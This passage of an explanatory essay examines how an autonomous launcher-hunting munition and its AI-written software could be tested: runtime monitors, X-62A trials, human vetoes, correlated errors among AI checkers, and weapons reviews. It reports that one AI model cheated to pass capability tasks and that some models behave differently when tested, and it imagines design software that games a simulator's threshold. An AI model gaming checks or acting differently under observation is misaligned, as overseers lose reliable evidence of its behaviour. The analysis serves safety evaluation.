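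The same method shows how much room the munition would need to turn. An aircraft flying at speed V and banked at an angle φ turns with a radius of V² / (g × tan φ), where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 50 metres per second and 45 degrees, the radius is about 255 metres, so a munition approaching a boundary head-on has to start turning at least that far away. It takes eight seconds to turn parallel to the boundary, and a wind of 10 metres per second would push it another 80 metres in that time. If its position estimate could also be wrong by 100 metres, the monitor has to intervene 435 metres from the boundary.

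In September 2024 the team ran 14 tests over five flights, in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The X-62A stayed between its altitude floor and ceiling and never crossed the geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. It exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. It also bobbed near the altitude floor as control shifted between the pilot and the monitor. Some tests involved rapid losses of speed, which the monitor was not set up to limit.

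A hostile pilot makes this a much better test than routine flying would be, but the pilot attacked the limits and not the sensors. The mathematical guarantee also applies to the simplified model. Even if the tests had been a random sample, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent. Singletary also heads a company that develops this kind of safety software.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

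The X-62A had already flown with AI pilots trained by machine learning. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme began with simulated dogfights, in which AI pilots beat humans five times out of five. These AI pilots had not yet learned to respect combat training rules, weapons engagement zones or the limits that prevent damage to the aircraft, so their score measured only effectiveness.

AI pilots first flew the real aircraft in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines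 per flight. The team uploaded some of these changes during flight. If testers restart the count after each change, the 21 flights provide very little evidence about any one version.

Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could disengage the AI independently, but they didn't have to during the dogfights. Kohler explains that machine learning had previously been forbidden in this role because of the risk and the lack of such independent control. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials wouldn't disclose how often the AI won, and that the programme's manager said the flights were meant to show that such software can be tested safely. The flights support that claim, but because nobody had to intervene, they provide no evidence about how quickly a safety pilot would catch a dangerous mistake.

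The tests also differed greatly from combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A had not yet included. Work with real-world sensors has since begun, and in April 2026 an AI pilot used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's own announcement, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), claims 27 intercepts over eight flights but doesn't give the number of attempts. A safety pilot was aboard every time, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. The accounts mention only one target aircraft, so the intercepts apparently didn't test whether the AI could choose the right target.

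There is less public evidence about automatic monitors that supervise learned pilots. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a monitor with a learned pilot on a detailed model of the X-62A, but only in simulation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists conditions for flight-testing such a combination, including clear weather, a fixed altitude band, and scenarios planned and simulated beforehand. Those conditions are sensible for a first flight, but an enemy would not keep to them. The April 2026 flights also tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, which gives no results.

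### Limits on area, time, targets and attacks

A commander can also reduce the risk by restricting a weapon's use, so that it has fewer opportunities to go wrong. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states limit the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, as well as the duration, area and scale of its use.

Suppose a commander plans to search 100 square kilometres for two hours, then learns that the launchers use one road, so searching 10 square kilometres for 20 minutes would be enough. Area multiplied by time falls from 200 to about 3.3 square-kilometre-hours, a factor of 60. If civilian traffic is spread evenly, the number of vehicles wrongly flagged by the classifier would fall from 49 in the earlier example to about one. Testers would also have fewer kinds of terrain and traffic to cover. These gains depend on good intelligence about the launchers,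 and without it a tighter limit mostly means finding fewer of them.

Some limits are much easier to enforce than others:

| Limit | What the monitor needs | How an enemy could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A clock | Difficult from outside |
| Area | The munition's position | Jam or falsify satellite signals |
| Total attacks by a group | A count shared by radio | Jam the radio |
| Type of target | Recognition of the object | Disguises and decoys |
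| No people nearby | Recognition of people | Hide people or display dummies |
| No excessive civilian harm | A legal judgement | Hide or change the facts it depends on |

A single munition has one warhead, so a limit on the number of attacks matters mainly for groups. If a commander launches ten munitions but allows only three attacks, each munition has to signal the others when it attacks. If jamming blocks these signals, the group may exceed the limit, or all of the munitions may have to refrain from attacking. The commander could avoid the problem by arming only three, although the other seven could then only search.

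### What a monitor can measure

A simple monitor can check limits on time and area. A monitor that checks for bystanders needs its own recognition software, so it is no longer simple and may make the same mistakes as the software it supervises. The Department of Defense says that even for ordinary safety, defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Haugh and colleagues point out that a monitor would have to intervene whenever the machine misinterprets its surroundings, as well as when it is about to make a dangerous movement. To detect every misinterpretation, the monitor would need better information about the surroundings than the machine has.

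Repeated checks only partly make up for this. Suppose the monitor checks for people five times during a dive, and each check has a 10 per cent chance of missing people who are there and the same chance of raising a false alarm when nobody is. If the errors are independent, all five checks will fail in only 1 in 100,000 dives where people are present, but false alarms will stop 41 per cent of dives where nobody is. The extra checks add much less if one tarpaulin hides the people from all five checks, as with a second look at a water tanker.

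An enemy can also interfere with a simple limit on area. If jamming blocks the satellite signal, the munition can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows with time. If the error grows by a kilometre an hour, a munition that must stay inside a square 10 kilometres on a side has to keep its estimated position within a square 8 kilometres on a side after one hour and 6 kilometres after two. It would obey its orders but lose 64 per cent of its search area. False satellite signals are worse, because the monitor may not detect the error and so may not widen its margin. The munition could then leave the area while its recorded position was still inside.

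### Provoking a stop

The safeguard also gives the enemy a new way to defeat the weapon. Haugh and colleagues describe illusions of nearby objects that repeatedly trigger an uncrewed aircraft's collision avoidance, and call for research on attacks designed to set off fail-safe behaviour. An enemy could protect launchers from the munition by surrounding them with dummies. The monitor would stop every dive, so the munition would comply with the law but the launchers would survive. A commander might then be tempted to switch the monitor off, so testers should measure how often an enemy can trigger a stop as well as how often the monitor misses a real danger.

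The monitor also has to stop an attack safely. The X-62A's monitor could blend two steering commands, but the munition can't partly attack a lorry, so its monitor has to cancel the dive completely, and early enough for the munition to pull up. Suppose the munition dives at 100 metres per second at an angle of 45 degrees and can curve upwards at 3 g. The curve then has a radius of about 340 metres, and the munition loses about 100 metres of height before it levels out. In a straight dive it would lose that height in 1.4 seconds, so if a bus appears less than 1.4 seconds before impact, the monitor can at most disarm the warhead, and the munition will still hit the ground at high speed.

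The monitor itself needs testing, as Haugh and colleagues and the Department of Defense both point out. A small monitor for time and area is well suited to formal proof. Such a proof could show that the munition will never start a dive when its recorded position is outside the area, but testers would still have to find out how far the recorded position can be from the true one.

### Human veto

An operator with a cancel button can respond to things that no instrument measures, such as a driver waving a white shirt, but needs time to do so. If the munition starts its dive a kilometre from the target, it arrives in 10 seconds. Pulling out takes 1.4 seconds, and the video and the return signal each add a one-second delay, which leaves the operator 6.6 seconds to notice a problem and decide. That may be enough for one munition, but if ten find targets at the same moment, the operator has less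 than a second for each.

The operator also needs a radio link, unlike the X-62A's safety pilots, who sat in the aircraft. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 60 per cent of flights. If the munition must break off when it loses the link, jamming prevents 60 per cent of the attacks. If the munition may continue, nobody can cancel those attacks, and an enemy who is jamming the link may well be using decoys too. Both sides in Ukraine have fitted drones with fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed, but a cable limits range and could easily snag while a munition circled for two hours.

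A commander could set a different rule for each place. After losing the link, the munition might be allowed to finish an attack over the salt flat but have to break off near the market. Someone would have to map those zones before launch, and the munition would need to determine its position accurately despite enemy jamming.

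## Machines that design and check other machines

People can't do all the work of writing the munition's software, inventing tests for it and marking the results. If a team simulated 100,000 flights and an expert spent ten minutes marking each one, the marking would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. The team would have to repeat much of the marking after every change to the software. An enemy may adapt within weeks, as Russian forces did to the Excalibur shell, so an army that wants to keep up will probably hand much of this work to other machines.

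### Writing, testing and judging

A machine can write the munition's software, generate tests for it, or judge whether it behaved correctly in each test. If a machine writes faulty software, a good test may reveal the fault. If a machine generates the tests and never includes a crew that surrenders, the results will show no problem and no sign that a case is missing. If the machine that judges the results can't distinguish a surrendering crew from a fighting one, it will judge the munition's behavior incorrectly even when the tests include a surrender.

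Parnas wrote in 1985 that large software firms had separate groups of testers because programmers cannot be trusted to test their own programs adequately. The same reasoning applies to machines. Suppose an AI model takes "people" in the rule "do not dive when people are near the target" to mean only people who are standing up. If the same model writes the software, generates the tests and marks the results, it will overlook a family lying in a ditch at all three stages, and the munition will pass.

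Mullins, whose software searches for failures in underwater vehicles, also trained programs to imitate a vehicle's control software and take its place in simulations, which could then run faster than real time. An imitation may copy ordinary behaviour well but not reproduce a rare failure, so testers would have to repeat the important runs with the original software.

All of these machines need checking too. If a second program checks the judge, somebody has to check the second program, and so on. This chain of checks can end only at something people can examine for themselves, such as a short program or a sample of recordings.

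### Parnas on automatic programming

People hoped that computers would write their own programs long before AI models could. In one of his essays on Reagan's missile shield, Parnas traced the idea to a 1940s paper by Saul Gorn. Programmers then punched holes in paper tape, and Gorn's "automatic programming" meant entering a short code and letting the computer punch the holes. The phrase later referred to languages such as Fortran. Parnas concluded that it had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. He accepted that better languages had made programs more reliable by giving programmers fewer details to handle.

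He didn't expect the same benefit for the shield, because nobody had the information to write a specification that people could trust. Without that information, he wrote, automatic programming was "no help at all". In another essay he asked whether any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at missiles in flight. If nobody could, there was no expertise to put into a program.

Parnas also doubted that automatic programming very different from the practice of 1985 would become practical for real-time systems. That prediction looks weaker now that AI models can write working programs from a description in ordinary English. His point about specifications has held up better. If an engineer asks a model for software that attacks only missile launchers and avoids excessive civilian harm, the model will produce a program that contains some guess about how much harm is excessive.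 A human programmer might have asked the engineer what counts as excessive. A gap in the specification is easier to miss when a model writes the program quickly and fluently.

### Thompson's compiler

Reading the finished program carefully may not be enough either. People write and read source code, which a program called a compiler translates into the instructions that the computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a three-step method for hiding a flaw in that translation.

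1. He altered the source code of a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed.
2. He added another alteration, which took effect when the compiler compiled a new version of itself. It inserted both alterations into the new version.
3. He compiled this source code, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both alterations from the source code.

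The source code of the compiler and login program was now clean, but every new compiler still contained the alterations and passed them on. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code. He said he could have hidden the alterations in any program that handles other programs, and that such flaws are harder to find the closer they are to the hardware.

Thompson's flaw was deliberate, but tools can pass on accidental errors too. A training program produces the munition's recognition software from labelled pictures. If an AI model labelled the pictures and marked some water tankers as launchers, the munition could make the same mistake, and nobody would find the error by reading the training program. To clear the munition by inspection, testers would have to examine the labels, the training program, the compiler, and any AI models that helped to produce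 them. Testers can run trials of the finished weapon without knowing where a fault came from, but those trials have the limits on coverage and sample size described in earlier sections.

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, later worked out a countermeasure in his doctoral dissertation. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, it should match the final product bit for bit. The method can miss the flaw if the unrelated compiler contains the same one. It would also be difficult to apply to learned software, because two training runs rarely produce exactly the same numbers.

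### The value of independence

Suppose two programs look for faults in the munition's software and each misses 5 per cent of them. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time. If their misses are correlated, the chance that both miss a fault is

p² + r × p × (1 − p),

where p is the chance that one checker misses it. The correlation r is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two checkers always miss the same faults.

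| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, about ten times as many faults get past both as when their misses are independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number.

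Engineers can't easily show that two programs fail independently when they rarely fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. If two programs each fail on one flight in 100,000 and are independent, they fail together on one flight in 10 billion. By the three-over-n rule, a team would need 30 billion flights without a joint failure to show that rate, as many as it would need for a single program that reliable.

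### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s some engineers wanted to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. Some also saw the separate versions as a test oracle. They could run two versions on a huge number of inputs and count every answer on which the two agreed as correct, so nobody would have to check the results.

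Both ideas assume that separately written programs fail independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar readings whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

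Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and a preliminary analysis found that these shared faults always appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the results differ in borderline cases. Other students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, considered only one of the two arrangements in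 which they do. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there.

The 200 acceptance tests didn't filter out the worst program, which was wrong on almost 1 per cent of the million inputs. A program with that failure rate has about a 14 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests.

The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Supporters of the method also criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had misstated their work. They concluded that the method might still work but could be less reliable than the assumption of independence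 predicts.

### The experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. They had each of 23 AI models write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million random inputs.

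The failures were still far from independent. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Most of the shared failures came from a geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Changing the programming language didn't help, since in each of the three languages, programs failed together on 419 inputs.

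Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, but more than half of all the single-program failures came from one program with 10,469, and a vote easily removes an outlier like that. The worst groups still failed 419 times, the same as the number of failures the programs shared. Voting therefore works well against mistakes that one program makes alone but poorly against mistakes that several programs share. Several programs could easily share a misunderstanding about which people count as civilians.

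### Shared mistakes among language models

Every input to the anti-missile program has an exact right answer, but judging an attack is often more like answering a question about facts or law. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, share mistakes on such questions too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33 per cent of the time.

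Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, so buying from different suppliers helps somewhat. But more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An army using these two as separate checkers would have gained almost nothing from the second.

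A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test of 15 models on legal questions. The best model got 90.5 per cent right, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but there was no way to tell which model was right. A panel of AI lawyers judging the munition's attacks could have the same problem.

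Other measurements suggest that correlations can be high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. If two checkers each missed 5 per cent of faults, and their misses were correlated that strongly, 3.9 per cent of faults would get past both. Forecasting errors are different from missed faults, though, and nobody appears to have published the corresponding figure for weapons software.

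In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a review by a second model still contributed moderately more new findings than a second review by the same model. Two reviews by the same model shared 52 per cent of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37 to 46 per cent. These figures cover only the defects that reviewers found, so they don't show how many both missed.

### Models that judge similar models

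A further weakness of AI judges is that they tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of many others without seeing the correct answers. One judge, from the Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent correct. In a multiple-choice version that could be scored exactly, the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy.

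Kim and colleagues explain part of the effect. A judge that would make a certain mistake itself will mark it as correct when another model makes it. The models both teams studied are now old, but both teams found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, so it would be risky to assume that newer judges are free of the problem. The verdicts of models that judge software also depend on the choice of model, the type of task and the wording of the instructions, according to *Bias in the Loop* (2026).

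The measured score can also depend on what the judge counts as success. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had sometimes cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. The estimate ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR didn't consider the figures robust.

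The same thing could happen when a machine designs weapon software to score well in a simulator. Suppose the simulator records a violation only if a bus is within 50 metres of the explosion. The design program may then produce software that regularly strikes 51 metres from buses, which would score perfectly but still endanger passengers. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in trials may not continue in use.

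### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written software

The US military already expects to use AI in this work. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. They encourage developers to use AI to write software, but developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. Developers remain accountable for the code, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security.

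Those rules are sensible, but the main difficulty is the amount of code to read. If a careful reviewer can read 200 lines an hour, a million lines would take 5,000 hours. A team under pressure might read much faster, or classify fewer changes as safety-critical. Developers could reduce the reading without weakening the review by keeping critical functions small and isolated, as engineers did in the HACMS helicopter. It is also unclear from Harper's account whether choosing targets counts as a safety-critical function. A change that made the munition more likely to attack buses might not affect the safety of its own crew.

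The rules require teams to record which models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test the software. This record could be very useful because a tester could see whether one model wrote both the program and its tests. But it wouldn't prevent this, and Harper mentions no requirement to use different models for the two jobs. The record also wouldn't show that two models make the same mistakes when their names don't suggest it, as with the Google and Writer models.

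### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, shows what machines can do when checking their work is easy. Seven finalist teams built systems that searched open-source software for security flaws and wrote repairs without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted, or about four in five, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, far less than a human expert would charge for days of searching.

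The organisers had a strong oracle for checking whether a system had found a flaw. The system could supply an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and anyone could confirm this by running the program on that input. Repairs were harder to judge because a change can stop a crash but break something else, so the organisers also had to check that the software still worked.

These methods should transfer well to parts of the munition that an enemy might hack, such as its radio and navigation software. They transfer much less well to the choice of targets. The munition's computer doesn't crash when it selects the wrong lorry, so testers need another way to detect the error.

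### Where the regress can stop

A machine-written proof is the best case because nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote it. The proof may have millions of steps, but a proof checker small enough for people to read can verify each one. Thompson's objection still applies to the compiler that built the checker, though a team can reduce that risk by running the proof through a second checker written by different people. This method works well for limits on time and area, but the choice of targets lacks the specification that a proof would need, which is the problem Parnas described.

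Where proof isn't possible, teams can use checkers that rely on different kinds of evidence. Three language models from different companies may all overlook people under a tarpaulin if they look at the same photograph. A heat sensor might detect them, and a map of schools and clinics would at least show where people are likely to be. The sensor and the map have weaknesses too, but there is less reason to expect them to share those of the models.

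A team can plant faults on purpose, called seeded faults, to measure how well its checkers work and how much their misses overlap. Suppose the team plants 200 faults and each of two checkers misses 10. If their misses were independent, the checkers would have about 0.5 misses in common on average. If they have five in common, the correlation between their misses is about 0.47, and the second checker is much less useful than an independent one would be.

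Without planted faults, close agreement between checkers can be misleading. Suppose the software has 100 faults and each of two checkers finds 80. If the checkers were independent, they would have about 64 findings in common and would find about 96 faults between them. If they instead had 76 in common, they would find only 84. A standard estimate of the total multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 80 × 80 / 76, or about 84. The team would conclude that it had found every fault when 16 remained.

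Planted faults may differ from natural ones, especially if AI models from the same family both plant them and search for them. Scoring the search can also require another model, which itself needs checking. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real scientific papers to measure how many of the errors AI reviewers would detect. Three AI models judged whether each reviewer had found the error, so the study then had to test whether those judges favoured reviewers from their own model family.

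People can also check a sample of the machine's work. Suppose an AI judge has approved 99,000 of 100,000 simulated flights, but one approved flight in 1,000 contains a wrongful attack. An expert who reviews 300 random approved flights has only a 26 per cent chance of finding a wrongful attack. By the three-over-n rule, reviewing about 3,000 would raise the chance to 95 per cent. At ten minutes each, this would take 500 hours, or about two weeks for a team of six. The number of reviews needed depends on how rare an error the team wants to rule out, and hardly at all on how many flights the machines simulated.

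People should review a random sample of the flights on which two AI judges agree, as well as the flights on which they disagree. Reviewing only the disagreements, as many teams would prefer, finds errors quickly but misses the errors that both judges make. The human reviewers also need better information than the AI judges had, such as the simulator's own record of where everyone was. If they see only the munition's blurred picture, they may make the same mistakes.

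### Checking against an enemy

For many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. If the same were true of weapons, a fairly simple checker could supervise a much more capable design program, and people could supervise the checker.

Some claims about the munition are easy to check. If a red-team program reports that the munition attacks a bus with a certain pattern painted on its roof, testers can paint the pattern on an empty bus and see whether the munition attacks it. A single trial may be enough to confirm the weakness. Finding a weakness can also take far fewer resources than building the system, as it did with KataGo.

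A munition complies under enemy action if nothing the enemy can practicably do will make it attack unlawfully more than very rarely. No single trial can confirm this. A search that finds no way to trick the munition into unlawful attacks is convincing only if the checker is at least as good at finding such tricks as the enemy will be, and the enemy may have the same AI tools and several months to use them.

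An army that is better than its enemy at finding weaknesses in the munition can still miss one that the enemy finds. Suppose the munition has 20 weaknesses, and the army's machines find and repair each with a probability of 80 per cent, while the enemy finds each with a probability of 20 per cent. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the army misses a given weakness and the enemy finds it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent.

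Correlation between an army's own checkers is a drawback, but the army benefits when its enemy's search for weaknesses is correlated with its own. If the enemy uses similar AI models, it will mostly find weaknesses that the army has already repaired. If the enemy searches in a different way, as the Marines did with their cardboard box, it is more likely to find the ones the army missed. An army can't choose how its enemy searches, so its red team should include people and methods as unlike its own machines as possible.

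## Who does the testing, and under what pressure

A red team that looks for weaknesses is useful only if somebody hires it, gives it time and acts on what it finds. In most countries no independent body tests weapons this way. The contractor tests its own product, the armed force that wants the weapon tests it again, and government lawyers decide whether it is lawful. The United States also has a test office that is independent of the armed services and reports to Congress, but since 2025 the Pentagon has cut the office's staff by more than half.

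### The weapons review

A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon. When a party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 obliges it to determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't specify who should carry out the review or what evidence they need, and it doesn't require the state to publish anything.

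Reviewers usually begin by checking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether troops can aim it at a military target. The launcher-hunting munition would probably pass both checks. Deciding whether troops can lawfully use it in the way the army expects is harder, because that depends on test results. Reviewers can attach conditions, so they might approve the munition only for open country.

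More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States is not, but it has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since 1974. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute, an international law centre in The Hague, Kwik (2025) sees growing agreement that customary law imposes a basic version of the duty on every state. Far fewer states have a regular review procedure. Estimates usually come to about twenty or fewer, and few of those states publish much about their procedures, so outsiders often can't tell whether a state reviews its weapons in secret or not at all.

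A review can also help investigators after something goes wrong. In *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, Massingham and McKenzie explain that the International Criminal Court can generally convict only people who intended an unlawful result or knew that it was virtually certain. Recklessness is not enough, so prosecutors have to show what the commander knew about the weapon. Reviews of ordinary weapons record facts such as range and failure rate. For an autonomous weapon, Massingham and McKenzie would add the training data, how predictable the weapon is and any evidence that it teaches itself. They also want armies to document who received this information.

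Suppose the review warned that the munition attacks a water tanker on one in ten flights at dusk. A commander who then sent it over a town at dusk couldn't claim ignorance. But a one-in-ten chance is far from virtual certainty, so the court might still be unable to convict.

### Reviews that go out of date

Reviewers have often treated a weapon's review as a single event shortly before a state adopts it. But Britain reviews weapons at several stages of procurement and again if their use or capability changes, and Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review after substantial changes. Frequent small software updates make such rules hard to apply, because each update may be too small to count as substantial.

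Kwik points out that a review can also go out of date when the weapon has not changed. In his hypothetical example, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month of operations because their software misreads a pattern on traditional clothing from one particular angle. The testers had included local clothing but not that angle. The software and the region have not changed, and only the army's knowledge is different, so most rules on repeating a review would not apply. Belgium's rules may be an exception, since they require a new evaluation when relevant information becomes available after the first.

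Kwik proposes that states treat every approval as provisional. They would keep collecting data from operations, revise the legal assessment and impose any new restrictions immediately. In the clothing example, reviewers might ban the drones from areas where people commonly wear such patterns.

Pooling the data matters because each unit sees few errors. Suppose ten units each fly the munition ten times a day, and it makes a wrongful attack on one flight in 1,000. In 30 days they fly 3,000 missions and should see about three wrongful attacks. But any one unit has a 74 per cent chance of seeing none, and a unit that sees one may well call it a freak accident. An office that receives all the reports has a much better chance of noticing a pattern, such as victims wearing similar clothes.

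Kwik admits that even this kind of review would probably take longer than the month in his example, so he also wants commanders to watch for harm to civilians after each attack and respond at once, without waiting for the lawyers. For the munition, that would mean keeping another drone nearby to film the result, which is expensive and sometimes impossible behind enemy lines.

The most obvious objection to continuous monitoring is its cost, which could be a heavy burden for states with small budgets, though they could require manufacturers to build recorders into their weapons. Another objection is secrecy, because a record of a weapon's mistakes would be useful to an enemy. Armies also have a reason not to keep such a record, because it could become evidence against them.

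Under a provisional approval, an army may also discover a weapon's faults by killing people. Kwik replies that this already happens, and that an army acting in good faith can at least prevent repetitions. He accepts that current law hardly requires reviews after adoption, so for now his proposal depends on states conducting them voluntarily.

### Testing from design to retirement

Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, reach a similar position from moral philosophy. They argue that a state has duties in how it prepares for war as well as in how it fights, and that thorough testing is one of them. They say testing should continue throughout a weapon's life, with parts of it repeated when troops take the weapon somewhere new. Testers should also compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a person doing the same job.

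Regan and Davidovic recommend gradual fielding, in which a system is given more freedom as evidence accumulates, as a junior doctor is. The munition could begin as an unarmed drone that reports launchers, then attack with an operator's approval, and finally choose its own targets over open desert. In the unarmed stage, staff could check thousands of its reports without anyone dying from a mistake. But those flights wouldn't test whether it breaks off a dive in time. An enemy also has little reason to trick an unarmed drone into reporting a bus as a launcher, and may save its best tricks until the munition is armed.

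Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, also calls for testing throughout a system's life, and he wants red teams that try to make military AI break the law of war. Such red teaming would fill the gap in DARPA's public measures. He says operators could also use the results to learn a system's weak points. Callahan has an interest in the idea because he works for Scale AI, which sells AI testing. But Kwik and Regan and Davidovic, who have no such product to sell, also favour continuous testing.

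### The Pentagon's test office

In the United States, each armed service has its own test teams. Congress created DOT&E, the independent test office, in 1983 to oversee them. By law, its director must approve the test plans and report the test results for programmes that will cost more than $525 million in research and development or more than $3 billion in procurement, in 2020 dollars. An army would have to buy 60,000 of the launcher-hunting munitions, at $50,000 each, to reach the procurement threshold. DOT&E can choose to oversee cheaper programmes, but it needs staff to do so.

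In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E. *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025) put the staff at 94 people before the order and 46 after it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later counted authorised civilian positions, and found that they fell from 126 to 30. DOT&E also had to end all contractor support within seven days. Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

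Staffing partly recovered, to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which reports on a GAO audit. The number of programmes DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some of the 92 programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, but DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, a staff of 46 would have no contractors to help and about 3.8 programmes per person, compared with 2.8 before the cuts.

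Weapons on the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes get the least independent scrutiny. One of these routes, the "middle tier", had roughly 110 active efforts in February 2026, and DOT&E was overseeing 15 of them. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law. They also reported gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Those gaps would seriously hamper testing of the munition. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not report a case of this happening.

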